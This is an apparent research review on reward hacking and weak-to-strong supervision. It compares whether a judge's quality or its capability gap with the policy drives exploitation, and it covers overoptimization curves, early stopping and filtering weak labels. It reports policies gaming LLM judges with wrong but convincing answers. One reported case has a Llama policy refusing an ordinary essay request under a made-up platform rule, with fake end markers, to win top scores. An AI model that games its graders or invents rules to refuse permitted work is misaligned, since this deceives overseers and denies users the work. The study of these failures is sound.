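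Training on the judges' rewards never raised a pairing's average accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 points, and with the weakest judges accuracy fell sharply. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo judge. Yet the judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded them. With the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

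To check whether the training recipe could improve accuracy at all, Wang repeated it with correct rewards. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its flat accuracy in the other runs may only mean that training was too short or too gentle.

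The accepted wrong answers were attempts to solve the problem rather than lone brackets or stock phrases. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of them and found that 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and most of the rest misread a number. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge still gave it a high score.

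### Better judges held out longer

Before running the relevant experiments, Wang chose two comparisons for which the two accounts predict different results. The judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Under the gap account, a judge with a bigger lead should resist exploitation for at least as long.

| Pairing | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps until $h$ reached 0.5 | Plateau |
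|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead gave way sooner and more completely. The judge with the higher AUC held out longer.

Across all 12 pairings, policies exploited better judges less deeply. The rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's lead and the plateau was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each model family, policies also exploited the larger judge less deeply. Neither AUC nor the judge's lead was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation.

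These figures favor the judge account, but Wang says they can't formally separate the two accounts. The difference between the two plateau correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat pairings that share a judge or a policy as independent. For a given policy, the judge's lead is its AUC on another scale minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between policies can separate the two measures, and the study had only two policies.

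The four judges that trained both policies allow a more direct comparison, because the judge stays the same while the policy gets stronger:

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

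Every judge was worse at telling the stronger policy's right answers from its wrong ones. AUC therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, and a stronger policy can lower the quality of the grading by writing more convincing wrong answers. Yet the stronger policy did not exploit any of the four judges noticeably more deeply. The 7B judge looked like an exception, but correcting for right answers that Wang's script had misread lowers the figure from 0.41 to 0.37, which removes the exception. One possible reason the stronger policy didn't exploit the judges more deeply is the break-even effect, since its honest attempts succeed more often.

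AUC also leaves a lot unexplained. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, 0.844 and 0.842, but the plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67. Wang looked for a better predictor among eight other statistics and settled on one before testing it on three new judges. That statistic ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly. AUC ordered all three pairs correctly, though guessing would do so one time in six.

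### Policies that are far ahead of their judge

Wang did not test the larger gap that worries people, between a very capable model and a much weaker supervisor. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the twelfth, a 0.6B Qwen3 model judged the 1.5B policy, but it was not much less skilled, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. The judge also came from a newer model family. Wang wrote beforehand that this pairing could not decide between the accounts.

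The result was uninformative, as expected. With the same policy, the small judge failed about as fast as the 1.5B judge, and the plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so a wider gap couldn't have made the result much worse.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a weak judge's errors grew by about the same amount with policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, which fits the view that the judge's own quality matters more. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give some support to the view that the capability gap matters more. They trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories that a judge would prefer, and measured quality with a separate 32B model trained on Reddit votes. With a 4B judge that reasoned before deciding, the two smallest policies' story quality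 was still near its peak when the recorded training ended. Quality peaked around step 320 for the 4B policy and around step 130 for the 8B policy, so it began to fall earliest for the most capable policy.

However, the 8B policy also reached the highest peak. When the 4B judge gave its verdict without reasoning, the 8B policy kept improving until about step 450. Both judges had the same number of parameters, so the kind of judge mattered more than the gap in size. Larger judges also produced better policies even when the judge was bigger than the policy. The gap explanation is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it.

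Testing only two or three policy sizes could also miss a sudden change. Wang cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, with abrupt shifts in behavior as capability increased. A policy might exploit its judge no more than a weaker policy does until it can, for example, reliably predict what the judge will overlook.

### A good judge on paper can be a bad grader

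The judge account has its own problem, which is that a judge's quality is hard to measure. In the arithmetic experiments, error rates measured before training gave little warning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of language-model judges can be just as misleading.

They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, which scored replies to ordinary user requests from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B parameters to give the same scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They then trained three open models of 4B to 8B parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

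With judges that didn't reason, every policy eventually scored near the maximum with its own judge and badly with the reference judge. A larger judge delayed this and raised the peak, but did not prevent it. With 4B and 8B judges that reasoned, the policies' scores from the reference judge kept rising. The judges' agreement with the reference judge, measured before training, would not have predicted this:

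| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge (0 to 100) | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, learned the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoned but never saw that reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then collapsed |

The researchers then read the outputs. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama policy with 8B parameters refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-reply marker, a note that the response had correctly refused, and the text of the invented rules. The reference judge gave this response the top score. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected, and rewriting the judge's instructions to target it didn't help.

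The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5. The other two starting models did not do as well, so the result may depend on the particular policy. Still, an 8B policy fooled two far more capable judges, even though they were accurate on ordinary answers. The policy never trained against GPT-4.1, so it had found a weakness that both judges shared.

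This experiment would have looked like a success from the reference judge's scores alone. Researchers who use a stronger judge in place of the true reward assume that the policy can't also fool that judge. Much of the evidence for both accounts depends on this assumption, though the GSM8K results don't, because they rely on known answers.

Raychev and colleagues also found that accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide, but their result on reasoning was the opposite. Judges that reasoned were more accurate in tests, but judges that gave only a verdict produced better policies in 7 of 8 comparisons. In one series, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. The studies may disagree because Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasons before scoring and Raychev and colleagues' does not. In each study, the judges that worked like the reference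 judge did better. Raychev and colleagues say their result may partly reflect shared preferences. When a larger Qwen model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The equation for the oversight games suggests a test. Researchers could fit the depth of exploitation as

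$$\text{depth} = c - a \cdot (\text{judge's ability}) + b \cdot (\text{policy's ability})$$

with both abilities measured as the share of the same problems that each model solves on its own. If $b$ is about as large as $a$, only the gap matters. If $b$ is close to zero, only the judge does. Estimating $b$ takes policies that range from well below each judge's ability to well above it, preferably from one model family so that family differences don't interfere. Wang recorded the solving ability of only two of the judges, and parameter counts are a poor substitute for it.

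Experiments also need to vary a judge's ability separately from its quality as a grader. One way is to degrade the grader deliberately. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4B policy against seven degraded versions of an exact checker, each with a fault in one stage. The exact checker also scored every answer, so the researchers could track step by step how the proxy reward diverged from the true reward. Repeating this with policies of several sizes would show whether a stronger policy exploits the same fault sooner or more fully. Debate training instead improves grading quality, since the critic helps the judge without making it more capable.

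Researchers should also measure AUC throughout training, on the policy's current answers, and record exposure for each policy.

The strongest evidence that the capability gap matters more would be a jump in exploitation when the policy becomes more capable than an unchanged judge, on a task with known answers, while the judge still rejects most wrong answers. A judge that already accepts almost everything, like the smallest one in Wang's study, leaves no room for such a jump.

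## How the amount of optimization changes the outcome

Differences in optimization budget may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. The budget is the number of training steps or epochs, or the model's divergence from its starting point. A common view is that a strong model trained lightly on a weak supervisor's signal becomes better than the supervisor, but one trained too long on the same signal fits the errors in the labels or exploits the errors of the grader.

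If that is right, true performance should rise and then fall during training, and a developer who stopped training at the peak would keep the gain. Some runs follow this pattern, but in others performance never falls, and in a few it never rises.

### Stopping early on weak labels

Burns and colleagues looked for this pattern in their training runs. Ordinary overfitting usually takes several passes through the data because the model has to memorize individual examples, but a student can overfit to a weak supervisor during the first pass. The supervisor's mistakes have regularities that also hold on examples the student hasn't seen.

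In reward modeling, when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, its accuracy, measured against correct labels, typically rose throughout training. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

On the language datasets, stopping each run at its best point gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. On reward modeling, the gain was only about 5 points. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling model 90%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. But finding the best point requires correct labels. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop recovered only about 5 of the 15 points on the language datasets. The 15 points may also be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to be higher than the true accuracy.

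The confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into its training targets, helps partly by making long training less harmful. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points with plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest students copied the fewest errors even when nobody stopped them early.

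### Theorems on when stopping early helps

In the model that Oliveira and Paquette analyze, stopping early is essential because the student starts at zero and learns each component of the labels at a different rate. If the rate for a component is $\psi$, then by time $t$ the student has learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of it. Suppose the truth lies in a component with a rate of 1 and the supervisor's errors lie in components with a rate of 0.01. At time 5 the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the errors. At time 500 it has learned nearly all of both.

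When part of the truth also has a slow rate, a model trained long enough to learn it also learns the supervisor's errors in every faster component. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which different parts of a task need incompatible stopping times, so no single stopping time gets the best possible gain.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. The artificial data imitate images made of patches. Some images contain an easy clue to the right class, some a hard clue and some both, along with noise. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on images that have only hard ones. These make up 30% of the images in the simulation, and the supervisor is right 85% of the time. The student can do better because the supervisor correctly labels images with both clues, and the student learns from them what the hard clue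 means.

The outcome depends on the number of weak labels as well as the length of training:

- With 75 labels, the student fit every label and ended up about as accurate as its supervisor.
- With 2,000 labels, it also fit every label but ended up more accurate.
- With 20,000 labels, it became almost perfectly accurate early on, while it still disagreed with the wrong labels. Further training made it fit those labels and lowered its accuracy.

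Oh and colleagues prove that the first two outcomes occur when data are scarce and that the early success occurs when data are plentiful. They observe the later decline but don't prove it. They attribute the decline to the student soon fitting the correctly labeled images, which then produce almost no penalty. The mislabeled images produce most of the remaining penalty, so they increasingly control the updates.

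A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar but weaker pattern. After 300 epochs, students were 1.4 points less accurate than their supervisors with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The students' accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the drop from 2.4 to 0.7 points could be chance.

Early stopping doesn't always help when some labels are wrong. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image networks on 5,600 correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the car labels. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had memorized all the car labels. The results were similar when the random labels were on photographs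 of cats and dogs.

They then derive an exact condition for a simpler learner that judges images by a fixed measure of similarity. One part of the measure, with strength $\mu_1$, learns the rule that the correct labels share. The other, with strength $\mu_\star$, gives the learner room to memorize exceptions. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, stopping early helps only when

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}$$

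The threshold is 0.83 when 20% of labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so early stopping helps more kinds of learners as noise increases. The amount of data doesn't change the threshold. In the example Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot, stopping at the best time improves accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

However, random labels are a milder case than a weak supervisor's systematic mistakes, which may be why the large student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments lost accuracy within an epoch and the large image networks didn't.

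### The overoptimization curve

The best-known measurements of excessive optimization against a grader come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict those labels.

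They optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no training of the policy. They measured the optimization budget by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, which for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

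$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases the true reward rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

For example, if best-of-n has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the slope of the curve is $1 - 0.5d$, so the true reward peaks at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4.

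| Replies to choose from | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The fall is gradual because divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Choosing from 60,000 replies instead of 147 loses a third of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000.

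A larger proxy, or one trained on more comparisons, gave a higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. This fits the view that the grader's own quality matters more than the capability gap, although the evidence covers only two policy sizes.

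In these experiments, penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting model had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from that model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach the peak and to go past it. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior greatly. An amount of divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be far too large for another.

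Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so optimization is less efficient but never lowers the average true reward. The fall must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from errors tied to particular kinds of reply.

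The curve also appears in methods that train a policy directly on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. The less capable models in that study relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

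### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. For a policy with divergence $K$ and a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

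where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among the possible replies and $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given question.

The inequality combines two limits on the gain. A policy that moves by $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the question. At most, the data can identify the best of these, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average.

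If $p$ is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the data limit is $\log 2001$, or 7.6, and divergence beyond that can't raise the maximum gain. With 10 million comparisons, the limit is 12.2. So a hundred times as much data allows about 60% more divergence and 27% more gain. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test the rule, a reward model with 70 billion parameters compared replies, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, against 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, though the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The fits were slightly worse when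 noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

The rule only describes a ceiling on the gain. With an ideal proxy, the gain would level off at that ceiling, but the rule doesn't predict how much a flawed proxy would lose with further optimization. The experiments also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies that approximates reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual policy training and with human preferences to future work.

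*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar model to make the strongest theoretical case that optimization must be limited. Its agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed, flawed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The theory limits how well the agent can optimize, which isn't the same as limiting the number of training steps.

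### A rubric study that followed the whole run

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI compared a proxy reward with a better one throughout training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. One criterion for a question about a headache might be that the answer mentions the symptoms that need emergency care. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

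The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, for measurement only. The reference reward counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three reference judges rejected.

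| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

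With the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply while the reference reward rose much less and leveled off. With the strong judge, the two stayed close together.

The medical runs showed the same pattern on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200, with 0.293. By step 450 its score had fallen to 0.277, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

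More training produced more errors of the same kinds. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes.

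In the medical runs with the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose about equally for all three policy sizes, but the reference reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy. The 32B run ended at step 400, so it shows no decline from its peak. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward instead of the one with the highest reference reward lowered the reference reward by 0.45% to 1.81%. By this measure, most of the extra training brought no benefit but did little harm.

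Each configuration had only one training run, so the differences between the peaks may be due to chance. The reference judges are also imperfect. On a set of answers graded by medical and science experts, they matched the experts about as well as the strong judge did.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, and a developer may not have a better judge at all. The Scale AI researchers therefore looked for a signal for when to stop training that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They call it the self-internalization gap.

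At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how likely the same policy was to write these answers with the rubric and without it. The signal is the average difference in log-probability per token:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

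It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would answer with it.

In the four main runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward, and their peaks were within 100 steps of each other. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, the signal peaked at the same step as the reference reward for the 7B and 14B policies and 75 steps earlier for the 32B policy. Stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the reference reward. The proxy reward always peaked at or near the end of training, so its peak did not indicate when to stop.

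The signal probably works because the policies could already write good answers when they saw the rubric. With the rubric, the untrained 7B policy scored 0.75 on the medical questions and 0.65 on the science questions, higher than it ever scored without the rubric, even after training. If a policy couldn't meet the criteria even with the rubric, its answers wouldn't provide a useful target. The signal also doesn't help with flaws in the rubric itself, which the last column of the table suggests were serious.

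When the reference models graded the strong judge's medical run with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized mistakes or other unwanted content.

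The best stopping point therefore depends on the measure. The strong judge's run should continue to the end if the goal is a high rubric score, but perhaps should not have been started if the goal is overall quality. These comparisons cover only the untrained policy and the final checkpoint, so quality may have risen before it fell.

### Runs without a peak

Some experiments had no useful early phase. Wang's policies hardly improved on math problems at any point, and errors planted in the arithmetic checker led to delays, plateaus or collapses.

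Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that knowing a proxy is imperfect isn't enough to predict how true reward will change with more optimization. The paper cites a 2025 analysis of best-of-n and similar methods by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible shapes. True reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that is always too high by the same amount is wrong about every answer, but it still ranks them correctly, so more selection doesn't lower true reward.

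Wahi also describes a case in which optimizing a model's written instructions, instead of its weights, led to exploitation without any improvement first. One revision raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at finding defects didn't change.

Wahi concludes that distance from the starting model doesn't by itself measure the risk. A small change can favor an exploit that the model already uses fairly often, and a large one can lead to behavior that the grader scores correctly.

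### When the budget acts as a switch

A hypothetical calculation shows when the amount of optimization decides the outcome. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 45% of the time, and a grader picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Some of the policy's answers use a trick that always gets the grader's top score but is always wrong. The table gives the chance that the chosen answer is right.

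| Policy and grader | $n=1$ | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trick, and the grader scores right answers above wrong ones | 45% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Trick in 5% of answers, and the grader ranks the rest correctly | 45% | 75% | 44% | 4% |
| Trick in 5% of answers, and the grader can't rank the rest | 45% | 39% | 21% | 2% |
| Trick in 50% of answers, and the grader ranks the rest correctly | 45% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

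Only in the second row does the amount of optimization determine whether training helps or harms. Without a trick, more optimization is always better. If the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the policy gains nothing useful before the trick takes over, so even light optimization does harm. If the trick is already common, it takes over before the policy can benefit from the grader's correct rankings.

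If the policy uses the trick in 0.1% of answers instead of 5%, the best $n$ gives a right answer 99% of the time, and even $n = 64$ gives one 94% of the time. Making the trick rarer therefore raises the peak and makes it less important to stop at exactly the right point. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict, because each update changes how often the policy uses the trick.

Similarly, with weak labels, stopping early helps if the student learns the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. The order depends on which is easier to learn. If the mistakes are very easy to learn, like the mislabeled long texts in the tests by Burns and colleagues, stopping early may not prevent the student from learning them.

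The grader's score rises with $n$ in every row of the table, so only checks by a more reliable method can show which row applies. If someone carefully checked 100 chosen answers at $n=1$ and another 100 at $n=4$, the share of right answers would rise by about 30 points if the second row applied and fall by about 6 if the third did.

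## Using a weak supervisor only where it is reliable

Early stopping limits how much the student learns from the weak supervisor's signal. Developers can also limit the signal itself by using the supervisor only on cases where they know or estimate that it is right, and relying on the student to generalize to the rest. For example, the hurried reviewer could judge only programs under twenty lines, and the student would have to generalize from those to what counts as correct in longer ones.

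Developers can train only on questions that the supervisor handles well, or collect a label for every question and discard the labels that look unreliable. They can also ask the supervisor for a kind of judgment it is better at, such as a suggestion for improving an answer instead of a verdict on it.

### Predicting which weak labels are right

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, select individual labels. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a weak label is correct, which they call the label's trust score. The method has four steps:

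1. The weak supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the activations of the supervisor's last layer at the end of each answer, and train the small network to predict from them whether the answer is right.
3. The supervisor answers new questions without known answers, and the network gives each answer a trust score.
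4. The researchers train the strong student on the answers with the highest scores and discard the others.

They tested this on general knowledge, mathematics and chess. The general-knowledge network learned from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and then scored answers to questions from five other multiple-choice datasets. In most of the mathematics runs, the network learned from one set of competition problems and scored answers to a harder set, Omni-MATH, and the students worked on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In chess, the network scored answers to the same kind of puzzles it had learned from.

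The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the 21 pairings. All students in a row trained on the same number of examples. Those in the "confident" column trained on the labels that the supervisor gave with the highest probability.

| Student and test | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Confident weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
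| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Across all 21 pairings, correct labels were significantly better than trusted weak labels in 7, significantly worse in 5, and not clearly different in the other 9. Filtering by confidence helped much less and was sometimes worse than no filter.

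In chess, training on trusted labels could beat training on correct ones because the filter also changed which puzzles the student saw. With the supervisor's moves on the selected puzzles replaced by the correct ones, the Qwen3-14B student scored 43.6, almost the same as before. Training on a random sample of puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9, so the selected puzzles weren't better just because they were easier. This kind of selection also takes a lot of data. If the supervisor solves 6.9% of puzzles, collecting 50,000 labels that are 95% correct requires at least 690,000 puzzles.

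The general-knowledge results are probably inflated. With the Qwen supervisor, the network's AUC was 1.00 on OpenBookQA, 0.998 on ARC, and 0.85 and 0.76 on the other two datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute these results to the size of MMLU's training set, about 100,000 questions. But that set was compiled from other question collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network may have been trained on many of the same questions with their correct answers.

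The researchers also used correct labels to decide how many weak labels to keep, which a developer without correct labels couldn't do. They then tried setting a trust-score threshold using 3,000 chess puzzles with known answers. This kept 16% of the weak labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. But this method still requires correct labels from the target task, and its statistical guarantee assumes that the developer chose the threshold in advance. After they corrected for trying thousands of thresholds, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15%.

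The network's performance also depends on the format of the task. When it learned from chess puzzles and then scored answers to multiple-choice questions, its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. Its calibration error was still only 0.03, because a network that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can match the supervisor's average accuracy by giving every answer a score near that average. A developer who moved such a filter from multiple-choice questions to code review could be selecting labels almost at random.

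### Weak labels as answer keys

The student models for mathematics were trained with GRPO, so it matters whether they could have exploited the supervisor's errors. The supervisor answered each problem once, and the researchers chose which answers to keep before training the student. They don't state the reward rule, but presumably the student earned a reward when its final answer matched the one the supervisor gave.

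If so, the student had no way to trigger new errors. A wrong answer in the key is tied to one question, and a policy rarely learns a general trick from such errors. The script compares only final answers, so stock phrases and persuasive explanations earn no reward.

Zhu and Kang found that a wrong key can still reinforce a mistake the student already tends to make. With the weakest supervisor, only about 69% of the 416 keys were right, but the 8B student still gained 91% of what it would have gained from correct keys.

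That figure may overstate the method's benefit, because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when their rewards have little to do with correctness. Unfiltered keys gave the same student 84% of the gain. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama student, which is less prone to this, and a Gemma supervisor. Unfiltered and confidence-filtered keys made the Llama student worse than before training, while 500 trusted keys raised its score by 5.3 points, nearly as much as correct keys. This is the strongest evidence that the filter itself helps.

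### From easy questions to hard ones

Omni-MATH grades its problems by difficulty, which shows which kinds of problems the filter kept. With the weakest supervisor, 83% of the kept answers came from the two easiest levels, which contain 25% of the problems. The two hardest levels contain 67% of the problems but supplied only 51 of the 416 kept answers, and only about 10 of those 51 were right. Filtering labels therefore works much like filtering questions, since the student learns mostly from easy problems and has to generalize to hard ones.

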